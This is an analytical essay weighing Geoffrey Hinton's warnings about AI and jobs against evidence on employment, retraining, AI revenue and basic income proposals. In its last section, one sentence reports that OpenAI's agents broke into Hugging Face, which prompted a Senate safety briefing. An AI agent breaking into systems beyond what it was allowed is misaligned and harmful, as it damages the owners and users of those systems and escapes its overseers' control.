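The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, used a broader test that needs no information about who uses AI. Its researchers tracked the share of American workers in each occupation and how quickly those shares changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the exposed occupations should shrink relative to the rest. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reports that the labour market was mostly stable over the first 33 months, to about August 2025. The occupational mix changed at about the same pace as it did after 1984 and 1996, when computers and then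 the internet came into commercial use, and the pace did not increase after ChatGPT's release.

This test would detect only very large job losses. The United States has about 2.8 million customer service representatives, so if a tenth of them lost their jobs, the occupation's share of employment would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. The mix of occupations also wouldn't change if every occupation shrank at the same rate, or if firms hired experienced people instead of beginners within an occupation. Payroll records show roughly this second pattern. A pace of change similar to 1984's also doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because computers eventually displaced a great many clerks and typists, over decades.

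The Brookings review covers most of this research and finds the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature, partly because researchers disagree about what to measure. For example, AI could easily do the tasks in some clerical occupations, but workers in them seldom use it, so these occupations count as heavily affected on one measure and hardly affected on another. Exposed jobs also differ from others in how much they rely on immigrants, how sensitive they are to tariffs and how much firms over-hired for them during the pandemic. Any of these differences could produce a gap between exposed and other jobs that could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

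The review is right that nobody has shown AI to be the cause of the trouble among young workers. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss that trouble, since the gap has persisted after several attempts to explain it away and has grown as AI has improved. The review's warning about weak early signals also applies to reassuring results. Fewer than a fifth of American firms used AI at the time of the review, and Goldman's latest figure is 25 percent of workplaces. A study that finds no effect while most workplaces don't use AI can't show that there will be none once the rest adopt it.

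### What this means for Hinton's forecasts

AI has probably begun to displace beginners in exposed occupations, freelance writers and call-centre workers, but on a scale that barely affects the national totals. Employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4 percent, which is clear evidence that one person with an AI assistant is not yet doing the work of ten across whole professions. If that were happening and demand for the work hadn't grown, employment in those occupations would have collapsed. Hinton's forecasts for paralegals and programmers are for dates still some years away.

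The Geneva claim concerns a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so unemployment of 4.0 percent doesn't refute it. Korinek and Suh's model and Garicano's theory both allow for a sudden change, and the figures shortly before it could look much like those of 2026. Mass layoffs wouldn't confirm the claim either, because they wouldn't show whether AI was doing the new jobs or nobody had created any.

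## New work created by AI so far

AI has also created jobs, and most of those counted so far are in construction. Other people train AI models, do new kinds of work in firms that use AI, or run businesses that AI made cheaper to start. How much this weakens Hinton's claim depends on whether the work will last and whether AI could soon do it too.

### Building data centres

Goldman Sachs estimates that the parts of American construction that build data centres have gained 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the overall construction trend would imply. Lichtenberg warns that this isn't a headcount. If those parts of the industry also won more work for other reasons, the estimate includes the resulting jobs.

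In June the same estimate was 212,000, so it has since grown by about 18,000 a month. That is more than the 11,000 jobs a month that Goldman thought AI was removing from the industries it affects. Both figures depend on a guess about what would have happened without AI, but they suggest that AI may currently be adding more American jobs than it removes.

Sen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* that essentially all the net job growth in construction and manufacturing this year was in four industries tied to data centres, utilities and related projects. Manufacturing as a whole still employs fewer people than it did at its post-pandemic peak, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026).

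Construction jobs end when a data centre is finished, and running it takes far fewer people. Suppose a data centre takes 1,000 workers two years to build, and companies start ten a year. Construction then employs 20,000 people at any time, and that number stays the same as long as companies keep starting ten a year. If they start only five a year, half the jobs are gone within two years. Companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings worldwide in 2026, and that spending would have to keep rising for the number of construction jobs to keep growing.

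The construction work created by data centres may not last. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* cites J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures showing that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against them in the November elections. Goldman expects AI to displace more workers in the years after 2027, so building jobs could start to disappear at about the time office workers need them most.

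AI won't be wiring data centres soon, because the work is physical. These jobs are therefore weak evidence against Hinton's claim in Geneva, which was about intellectual jobs. Hinton tells people to become plumbers, so a boom in work for electricians is roughly what he would expect.

### Training and checking AI

Intellectual work that AI has created for people would be better evidence against Hinton's claim, and the clearest example is teaching AI. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes Mercor, a San Francisco company that pays about 30,000 lawyers, doctors, cooks and other specialists by the hour to improve AI models in their fields. Some write scoring guides, which AI companies use to teach a model and grade its answers.

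Advertised pay for training AI models can be very high, but average earnings are much lower. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Esposito and Zhang cite a New York Times report that one company pays about 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, or 20 minutes' pay at the lawyers' rate, so most must work few hours or earn far less per hour. At average American pay, the money would fund about 21,000 full-time jobs. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the whole industry amounts to tens of thousands of full-time jobs, and that payroll statistics miss nearly all of them because the workers are contractors.

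Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, plans to expand this workforce "by many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude would mean 30 million people, more than a sixth of the American labour force. It is hard to see what they would all teach. A lawyer can sell similar advice to many clients, but an AI company needs to pay for a lesson only once. The work lasts only while people have knowledge that the models lack, and each good lesson leaves less to teach. Companies can train models on harder subjects, which probably explains why they will pay a lawyer $400 an hour, but fewer people are qualified to teach those subjects.

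Of the new occupations, this one best fits Hinton's argument, because the specialists are training AI to do the work they specialize in. Mercor also provides a small example of new work that went straight to AI. Interviewing 30,000 specialists would once have required many recruiters, but Mercor screens applicants with AI-run video interviews.

Checking AI's output might last longer, since somebody has to do it for as long as AI makes mistakes, but it may not take many people. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of one human reviewer catching the errors of fifty AI bookkeeping agents. If each agent does the work of one bookkeeper, the firm has created one job and eliminated fifty. Chatbot users in Denmark reported checking AI's output as one of their new tasks, but it added no paid hours.

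### New roles in firms that use AI

Ravindran and colleagues list occupations that barely existed in India before AI. These include forward deployed engineers, who fit an AI product to a customer's business, and escalation specialists, who take over cases that AI can't resolve. In Chennai, sanitation workers have retrained to operate robots that clean the sewers, so they no longer have to climb into manholes. Ravindran and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a theory and did not count how many people hold such jobs.

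A list of new roles can mislead if it doesn't show how many jobs were gained and lost. If a call centre replaces 100 agents with AI and 20 escalation specialists, it has created 20 jobs in a new occupation but lost 80 overall. Those 20 jobs exist because the AI can't handle some calls, so better AI would threaten them too.

Gupta and Kumar name seventeen emerging categories of work, mostly in supervising AI, setting rules for it and running it in particular industries. The categories come from a projection to 2030, not from observed hiring, and their number doesn't indicate how many people would work in them. The model multiplies estimates of what AI can do by how much of a workflow it can complete alone and by an assumed speed of adoption. It also puts 93 percent of the 236 occupations they studied at moderate risk or higher in the San Francisco area by 2030.

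Revelio Labs, which tracks employment through online professional profiles, has the closest thing to a count of new AI jobs. Esposito and Zhang report that, in its data, the number of people in AI-related roles has grown 19 percent since November 2022, compared with 3 percent for all other roles. How many jobs this represents depends on how many such roles there were to begin with. If they made up 1 percent of jobs in 2022, they would account for only about 6 percent of all the jobs added since. Revelio also finds that firms using AI have added staff faster than firms that don't. AI may help firms grow, or growing firms may have more money to spend on AI.

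Official statistics will take years to improve on this, because the Census Bureau is slow to list new job titles. Esposito and Zhang calculate that jobs with titles added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for just under 10 percent of American work in 2018. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for the years since ChatGPT's release.

Freelance work gives an earlier sign of whether people can keep new jobs that AI could do. In November 2026, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork reported that AI-related projects had bigger budgets and took more hours than comparable work, though the hourly pay was no higher. Clients also kept paying people for tasks that AI could perform. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it suggests that buyers don't switch to AI as soon as it can do the work, perhaps because they don't trust it or haven't tried it.

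### New firms

Starting a business involves writing code, contracts, advertisements and accounts, and AI makes all of these cheaper. Esposito and Zhang summarise three studies of whether more people are therefore doing it:

- Marchesi and Tang (2026) measured how far AI can help with the tasks of founding a firm in each industry. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent in the industries where it could help more, and the new firms were more likely to survive and grow.
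- Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found about 20 percent more start-ups in industries with greater exposure to AI. The new firms were smaller than usual, but total employment and pay in those industries rose.
- Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024), at the Census Bureau, found that applications to start businesses that develop or use AI jumped in 2023. These applicants were likelier than others to go on to hire someone.

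This is probably the best evidence so far that AI can create work outside construction. But an application or a registration doesn't necessarily create a job, and small firms that use AI heavily may stay small, since a founder who needed five employees in 2020 may now need one.

The number of American businesses with no employees also rose by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1 percent, compared with a typical 2.7 percent a year from 2012 to 2023. Private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs that year. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the new businesses' likely revenue is equivalent to 1.3 million average payroll jobs. They note that most such businesses are part-time and that the figures don't show that AI caused the increase.

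Even that conversion is generous, because a business has to pay its costs out of its revenue before the owner earns anything. At the usual growth rate, there would have been over 800,000 new businesses anyway, so at most about 740,000 need another explanation. Some of those may exist because people lost their jobs. A copywriter who loses a salaried job and registers as a freelancer counts as a new business, but may earn half as much as before.

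### Why losses might show up first

If AI has led to more new firms, those firms should eventually hire people. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, published in November 2026, Esposito and Zhang argue that payroll statistics quickly record the jobs AI removes but take longer to record the jobs it creates. Both work for micro1, an AI company that recruits experts to train models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. The company would benefit if people believed that AI creates work, and Esposito and Zhang say the kinds of work the statistics miss include work like that of micro1's contractors.

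They compare two uses of the same AI. An established software company uses it to answer support requests. The company already has a product and customers, so it may need fewer staff as soon as the AI works well enough. An entrepreneur uses it to write a new program. The code may be ready in a week, but the entrepreneur may work alone and unpaid until the program is reliable and people are paying for it. Payroll figures therefore show the lost support job this year, but may not show the entrepreneur's first employee for several years.

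Their historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while all older firms together lost almost 1 million. Firms that started in 1978 or later grew from 2.6 million jobs to 45.7 million by 1998, which was 42 percent of all payroll jobs. Older firms employed 5.7 million fewer people in 1998 than in 1978. Each year's new firms, taken together, still had about 80 percent of their original jobs five years later.

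These figures show how much an economy relies on new firms, but not that computers created the jobs. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, because it starts from zero, and the totals include jobs at a hairdresser's that opened in 1985 as well as jobs at Dell. Over any twenty-year period, old firms shrink and close while new ones take their place. Esposito and Zhang agree that the totals can't show the effect of a technology.

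They therefore compared 84 industries by how closely the automation patents of the 1980s matched their work. Relative to typical industries, older firms in clearly more exposed industries had lost jobs equal to about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment by 1982, while new firms had added jobs equal to less than 1 percent. By 1998 the loss had grown to 9.4 percent and the gain to 5.9 percent. The early loss is statistically significant, but the margins of error for 1998 are larger than the estimates. Even if the estimates are right, after twenty years new firms had replaced less than two-thirds of the jobs lost at older firms, so replacements for the rest would have had to come from other industries.

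### The simulated dip and recovery

Esposito and Zhang also built a model to see how long a gap between losses and gains might last. In their main simulations, AI gets 50 percent more work out of the same computing power and cuts the basic effort of starting a project by a quarter. Firms hand a task to AI when that is cheaper, counting the time people spend checking the result. The table shows how total paid hours change.

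| How the improvement arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Time to recover | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, and existing products can expand immediately | 0.07 percent | About 4 years | Up 0.27 percent |
| At once, but existing products take time to expand | 4.58 percent | About 3 years | Up 0.32 percent |
| Over seven years, and existing products take time to expand | 0.23 percent | About 7 years | Up 0.32 percent |
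| At once, with slow expansion, and people want more leisure as they get richer | 4.59 percent | More than 25 years | Down 0.52 percent |

Hours worked fall sharply when firms save labour before they can find customers for more output. If the improvement spreads over seven years, new work arrives almost as fast as old work disappears, and hours dip only slightly. Esposito and Zhang think this slower spread is closer to what is happening. In the last case, hours stay down because people choose to work less.

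The recovery depends on assumptions that Hinton would reject. In the model, wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can. When AI arrives all at once, pay drops by 9 percent, but everyone who looks for a job finds one. The model therefore can't produce technological unemployment.

It also assumes that each task handed to AI will always take a fifth of the human time it took before, for checking and correction. More output therefore always means more hours for people, so growth can bring the work back. If AI could check itself, as a superintelligence presumably could, output could grow without adding human hours.

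The simulated improvement in AI is also small. The largest one Esposito and Zhang tried doubles what AI gets out of the same computing power, whereas Roodman and Bye estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year. The measures differ, since AI that answers a test question cheaply may still be an expensive way to finish a piece of work, but the gap is large. The model is a reasonable account of how an economy might absorb a moderately useful tool, but it is little help in predicting the effects of the AI that Hinton described in Geneva.

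### No pattern in the payrolls yet

Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries between late 2022 and early 2026 to see whether AI had begun to create or destroy jobs. In an average industry, new workplaces added jobs equal to 16.2 percent of 2019 employment, and existing ones lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent. In industries where AI could do clearly more of the work, the gains were 0.2 percentage points larger and the losses 1.1 points larger. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

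Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this result doesn't support their model. The model predicts no pattern in payrolls at this stage if AI spreads over seven years, but there would also be no pattern if AI had no effect on employment. The test is also imprecise. Payrolls at existing workplaces in the more exposed industries could have fallen almost 5 points more than at others, or about 2.5 points less, and the difference could still have been due to chance. The result does count against a sudden shock, because an immediate fall of more than 4 percent in paid hours across the economy would have been obvious.

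They expect a real effect to appear within occupations, especially in the hiring of beginners, before it changes the totals for whole industries. The ADP payroll records show a gap of that kind for young workers, but so far no equally clear sign of the gains.

Delays in counting new work could make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is. When Esposito and Zhang assumed that new work takes one to three years on average to reach the statistics, a true dip of 0.23 percent looked like one of 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the recovery seemed to take up to five years longer. They propose tracking the ratio of paid hours in new activities to paid hours that automation has displaced. A ratio below one would support Hinton's claim at Georgetown that there will be too few new jobs. But the ratio counts only people's hours, so it would be just as low if there were plenty of new work and AI did it.

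Their rough historical version of the ratio is 1.09 for 1990 to 2018, meaning that the work they assign to new job titles slightly exceeded the amount by which other occupations fell behind the growth in total employment. Nobody has calculated the ratio for AI, since that would require knowing which hours AI displaced.

### Forecasts of more jobs

The best-known optimistic forecast, from the World Economic Forum, is for a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030. In 2024 the Forum asked more than 1,000 large employers how they expected their workforces to change, then applied the answers to international employment figures covering about 1.2 billion workers. The forecast is therefore based on employers' opinions, and it may miss some gains because employers can't report the plans of firms that don't exist yet.

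Only a small part of the forecast is about AI. As Advisor Perspectives points out, the fastest growth is in jobs such as farm work, delivery driving and construction, and is due to population changes. The employers expected AI and related technology to create about 11 million jobs and displace 9 million, and they answered before AI agents could take on day-long projects.

Gartner has made similar forecasts for years. In 2017 it predicted that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million. Nobody can say whether it was right, because national statistics don't classify jobs by whether AI created them.

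### Jensen Huang's case for more jobs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the most prominent person arguing that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. In August he said that chip plants, computer plants and data centres were creating "hundreds of thousands of jobs" (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). He was answering Bill Gates, who had warned of massive unemployment. In September Huang dismissed one of Hinton's estimates when the interviewer Ezra Klein put it to him, but that estimate was of the odds of AI causing societal collapse (Scribner, 2026, *"Enough predictions": Jensen Huang unloads on AI doomsday fears*).

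Nvidia makes the chips that fill these data centres, and has committed up to $105 billion to one in Ohio for OpenAI. Huang gains if governments and voters see the building boom as a source of jobs, which is a reason to check his numbers. Goldman's estimate agrees with this one. But 319,000 jobs is about 0.2 percent of the American labour force, and it can exceed the number of jobs lost to AI only because those losses are also still small.

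Some of his other claims are weaker. In May he told the journalist Becky Quick that the number of software engineering jobs was rising (transcript in Milken Institute, *Leading in the Age of AI*, 2026). Esposito and Zhang find that payrolls in computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to today's AI, have fallen since late 2022. Engineers work in other industries too, so he could still be right about the total. In September 2025 he told Channel 4 News that demand for skilled trades would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year". If the 319,000 extra construction jobs doubled every year, they would reach 10 million in five years, more than the American construction industry employs now.

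Huang bases his argument about office work on the difference between a job's tasks and its purpose. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "The job of a person has a purpose, and that purpose has many tasks." In his example, a radiologist's purpose is to make people well, and reading scans is only a task. He told Quick that when AI took over much of the reading, hospitals could treat more patients and wanted more radiologists. The example is a response to Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists. Huang concedes that some jobs are "basically the task", and his example, answering the phone, is close to Hinton's own.

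In the same conversation, he made the larger concession that automation would put more and more people out of work if today's work were all that humanity ever wanted done. He thinks it won't, because people have so much suffering to relieve and so many things they still want to create.

Hinton's claim can hold even if human wants are endless. There would always be more work to do, but people might not be the cheapest way to do it.

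IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026) reports that Huang expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and says companies will still have to give it purpose and context. Someone will presumably have to decide what a company is for, but a handful of people at the top could do that. A hospital pays a radiologist because her work helps make patients well. If an AI could do everything needed to make patients well, the hospital would still have its purpose but would not need to pay her.

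## Retraining, company profits and public income

Radiologists and call-centre agents whose employers no longer need them can retrain for other work or live on income that doesn't come from a job. In Geneva, Hinton ruled out retraining for call-centre workers, according to the AFP report that Tuoi Tre News carried. He is very likely right about courses that make people better at answering calls, but less obviously right about courses in other skills, since he himself tells people to train as plumbers.

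### What trials of retraining have found

The largest American trial of general retraining partly supports Hinton. Between 2011 and 2013, the research firm Mathematica randomly divided about 36,000 people who came to public job centres, many of them after a layoff, into three groups. The first could get only basic information, the second could also get individual help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus money for a course. Over the next 30 months, people who could get individual help earned 7 to 20 percent more than those who couldn't, depending on the data used. The offer of money for a course did not raise earnings further. However, many people in the other groups found courses anyway, and 30 months is a short time to make up for pay lost while studying.

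An older trial, run in Houston in the mid-1980s, is more relevant to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some displaced workers got help with looking for a job, and others got the same help plus classroom training. The training didn't improve their employment or earnings any further. One likely reason is that most participants had worked in offices, while the local college mostly taught technical trades such as repairing air conditioners.

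Retraining looks better over a longer period. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied Americans who had lost jobs to foreign competition and applied to a federal programme that pays for long courses. Some officials approved many more applications than others, so luck played a large part in who got in, although this was not a randomised trial. Those admitted gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who were turned down, but by then they were no longer earning more per year.

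Programmes tied to particular employers do much better. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that find out what employers in one industry need, screen applicants carefully and train those they accept for jobs in that industry. Earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34 percent, mainly because participants moved into better-paid occupations and less because more of them found work. Most participants were young or poorly paid, and the screening excluded many applicants, so a 50-year-old call-centre agent might gain less.

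Even these programmes help only if people keep the jobs they train for. Year Up, one of the most successful, gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month placement with a company. It cost about $28,000 per person and raised earnings by $7,000 to $8,000 a year, so the gains cover the cost in about four years. If AI took over the job after two years, a graduate would have gained only about $15,000. Year Up has trained people for IT support, financial operations and customer service, all jobs that AI could take over.

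Training doesn't create jobs either. In a trial in France, Bruno Crépon and his colleagues varied the share of young, educated jobseekers in each area who got help finding work. Those who got help found jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers nearby, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI took most office jobs, work would be scarce nearly everywhere, and retraining would affect who got the remaining jobs more than how many there were.

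So far, employers seem to think retraining is worthwhile. *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026) cites a 2025 New York Fed survey in which companies using AI were much more likely to retrain staff than to fire them, though those workers still had an employer with work for them.

### Can AI pay for itself without replacing workers?

Hinton thinks the companies selling AI need it to replace workers. In August 2025 he said that short-term profits were driving research for the owners of AI companies (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). On 31 October Bloomberg asked him whether their investments could pay off without destroying jobs. He said they couldn't, and that "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor" (Ma). He acknowledged that companies could also charge for chatbots,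 but evidently didn't think that would be enough.

Companies are spending over $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, and a rough calculation shows how much revenue they need to recover it. Suppose the equipment and buildings last six years on average, investors want a return of 10 percent a year, and 30 percent of revenue goes to electricity, staff and other running costs. Paying back $1 trillion with that return takes $230 billion a year, which requires revenue of about $330 billion a year for six years. If companies invest the same amount every year, they need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by the sixth year.

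Chatbot fees wouldn't bring in the roughly $2 trillion a year that AI companies need. A billion people paying $20 a month would bring in $240 billion a year, about an eighth of that amount. The companies could bring in enough by selling AI that replaces workers. The world's workers earn roughly $60 trillion a year, so if AI companies charged half of what the replaced workers cost, they would have to replace workers earning $4 trillion, or about 7 percent of the total.

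But firms could also pay for AI because it makes their staff more productive. If they paid AI companies half of the gain, $2 trillion in AI revenue would require $4 trillion in extra output. The support agents whom Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied became about 15 percent more productive with an AI assistant. The same gain among workers who earn a little under half of the world's pay would produce that much. Hinton's "can't" is therefore too strong, since the investment could in principle pay off without layoffs.

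A firm has to turn higher productivity into money. Where demand is elastic, it can recover the cost of the AI through extra sales. Elsewhere, the savings have to come mostly from payroll, even if the software was designed to help staff, so Hinton is probably right about those industries.

AI companies have large ambitions. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) linked public worry about jobs to a report that Anthropic planned to tell investors it saw a potential of over $30 trillion. That is about half of what the world's workers earn, and so much money seems unlikely to come from software budgets. But a planned pitch to investors doesn't show that customers will pay.

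Hinton told an audience at Georgetown University in November 2025 that AI companies were "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers", but they may lose that bet. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, cites an estimate by the bank HSBC that OpenAI won't become profitable before 2030 and could need over $207 billion to keep growing. Many investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost their money, though the country kept the railways. AI investors could do equally badly if competition keeps pushing prices down, because a company whose prices fall 13-fold must sell 13 times as much to earn the same revenue. Cheap AI could still replace workers even if investors lost money, so investors' returns are a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost.

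### Richer owners and poorer workers

In September 2025 Hinton told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would make "a few people much richer and most people poorer". According to Ma, he blamed this on the capitalist system rather than AI. The following month he told Bloomberg that the problem was "how we organize society".

Most people can become poorer while a country becomes richer if the labour share falls far enough. Imagine a country of 100 people in which 90 live only on wages and ten own all the capital. Total income is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI then raises total income by half, to 150. What happens to each group depends on the new labour share:

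| Labour share afterwards | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Up 25 percent | Up 88 percent |
| 40 percent | No change | Up 125 percent |
| 30 percent | Down 25 percent | Up 163 percent |

In the last row, 90 of the 100 people are worse off in a country that is 50 percent richer. Real countries are less neatly divided, because many workers have pensions or own their homes. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most people would gain little from rising profits.

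A fall in labour's share of income from 60 to 30 percent would be far larger than any in the modern American record. Even a fall that large wouldn't necessarily reduce workers' combined pay. In Restrepo's model, labour's share approaches zero while combined pay doesn't fall. Hinton's prediction requires the share to fall faster than total income grows, and he hasn't said why it would.

The "huge rise in profits" that Hinton predicts depends on how much competition there is. If only one call-centre company has good AI, it can cut its costs without lowering its prices. If its competitors all have the same AI, they undercut one another and the savings go to their clients, and perhaps eventually to the people who call. Workers lose their jobs in both cases, but in the second they may pay less for things.

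Denmark and the United States are both capitalist, so blaming "the capitalist system" is too vague. The Danish government collects over 40 percent of national income in tax and the American government about a quarter, so the same job losses would harm an American family much more than a Danish one. Hinton's remark to Bloomberg about how society is organised was better, since countries can organise themselves differently without abolishing private companies.

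He is also less certain than his remark about winners and losers suggests. In the same Financial Times interview he said that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". By November 2026 he was describing two possible futures to the Guardian. According to the translation in 虎嗅's *AI教父”最新警告* (2026), people will either learn to manage AI's risks and enjoy great abundance, or fail and face mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor and a society torn apart. He expected to know which within ten years.

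### Four ways to share the gains

The main proposals differ in whether they give people money, shares or work. The costs below are rough calculations for the United States, which has about 270 million adults and a national income of about $32 trillion.

| Proposal | How it would help | Cost or scale | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The government pays every adult, working or not | $3.2 trillion a year for $12,000 each | The country might need it before AI has made it rich enough to pay |
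| Taxes on AI companies, capital or computing | The government takes part of the owners' gains | About $200 billion a year from taking half of AI companies' profits | Companies can move, and competition may leave little profit to tax |
| Wider ownership | A public fund owns shares and pays everyone a dividend | A fund of $81 trillion to pay $12,000 each at 4 percent a year | The government has to get the shares before they become valuable |
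| Steering AI towards tools that need workers | Taxes and research grants favour such tools | Little public money, but possibly slower growth | Nobody can reliably tell in advance which tools will save jobs |

Several heads of AI companies favour some form of public income. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments will probably need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Elon Musk promises a "universal high income" and no poverty. These leaders give up little by making such promises, which make job losses easier for the public to accept.

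The usual objection to a basic income is that it would make recipients stop working. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund a trial in which 1,000 low-income Americans got $1,000 a month for three years while a comparison group got $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower. This is a real drawback, but it is small and would hardly matter in an economy that didn't need the work.

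Money is the bigger obstacle. The payments would total $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of national income, though better-off people would give much of theirs back in tax. Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. If AI companies reached $2 trillion in annual revenue and kept a fifth of it as profit, a 50 percent tax on that profit would raise $200 billion, or about $740 a year for each American adult. That figure assumes the United States could tax profits earned anywhere in the world.

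Most of the money would therefore have to come from capital in general. Owners of capital now get about $13 trillion a year, and the basic income would take a quarter of that. If AI doubled national income and cut the labour share to 30 percent, they would get about $45 trillion, and the same payments would take 7 percent. So a basic income would be fairly easy to afford in the future Hinton fears most, and hardest to afford if AI displaced many people without making the economy much richer.

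Amodei also has cheaper proposals for milder job losses. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) lists tax incentives for companies that keep their staff, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. The United States has tried wage insurance for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman and two colleagues found that the program got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. Wage insurance wouldn't help anyone who couldn't find a job.

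Another proposal is to tax automation itself. According to *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026), the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue that companies are in an automation race that none of them can stop alone, even if they know it will hurt them. A company that replaces a worker saves her whole wage, but the loss of her spending is spread over hundreds of other companies. If they all replace workers, they could all lose sales. A tax equal to the harm each company does to the others would remove the incentive to automate too much.

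A tax on automation would be very hard to apply fairly. A bank that replaces 500 clerks has clearly automated, but a new bank that never hired any clerks has nobody to lay off. Taxing only the first bank would push work towards the second, and the clerks would lose their jobs anyway.

Altman has come to prefer giving people ownership of assets. Knight reports that in May 2026 Altman said fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and proposed a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for everyone. Most people would have to sell their computing power to pay the rent, so its value to them would depend on its price, which has been falling quickly. A wealth fund is more practical. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years.

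A fund would have to be worth two and a half times America's national income to pay out as much as a $12,000 basic income. A government that bought the shares would also pay a price that reflects the profits investors expect, so it would make a large gain only if AI proved more profitable than they predict. It could instead require AI companies to hand over shares. This would in effect be a tax, but the shares would gain value if the companies succeeded.

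Acemoglu is the best-known advocate of steering AI towards tools that make workers more useful. He and two colleagues calculated that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at about 5 percent, so companies have a reason to automate even when the machine is no better than the worker. Narrowing this gap would be sensible whether or not Hinton is right.

Choosing which tools to support is harder, because an AI assistant for customer support agents needs workers but can also reduce how many a company employs. Steering would help least if AI became superintelligent, because a tool that needs a person would then cost more than one that doesn't. Acemoglu doesn't expect AI to change the economy that much. In the World Bank's *Daron Acemoglu on the Good-Jobs Imperative* (2026), the bank's chief economist introduced him with a chart from The Economist that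 puts him among the economists most sceptical of a large impact.

### What Hinton has asked governments to do

Hinton has clearly supported only one of these four proposals, a basic income. In May 2024 he told the BBC that he had advised Downing Street officials that it was a good idea, because the wealth from AI would otherwise go to the rich. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that it "won't deal with human dignity", because people also value having a job. He may think a basic income is necessary but not enough, although Ma describes the remark as dismissing Altman's idea. In the interviews that Ma and Fore report from that autumn, Hinton doesn't endorse taxes on capital or computing, wider ownership or steering.

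Some evidence supports his worry about dignity, since unemployed people are usually unhappier than their loss of income can explain. But German researchers found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their income and daily routine changed little. They were no longer expected to have a job. If hardly anyone had a job, being without one might therefore hurt less than it does now, though the years when only some people had jobs could be very bad.

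Hinton has recently talked to politicians mostly about safety. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at a private briefing for US senators that Bernie Sanders convened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Neither the preview, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), nor the later account, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), mentions jobs. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test AI models, much as the FDA requires evidence that medicines are safe. He told the Atlantic that regulation was "not to stop people getting rich by developing things".

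According to 虎嗅, Hinton told the Guardian in November that companies should have to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before they release it. A regulator could count lost jobs among the harms, but it would then have to predict how many people every employer would replace. That is much harder to test before release than whether a model will help someone attack a power grid.
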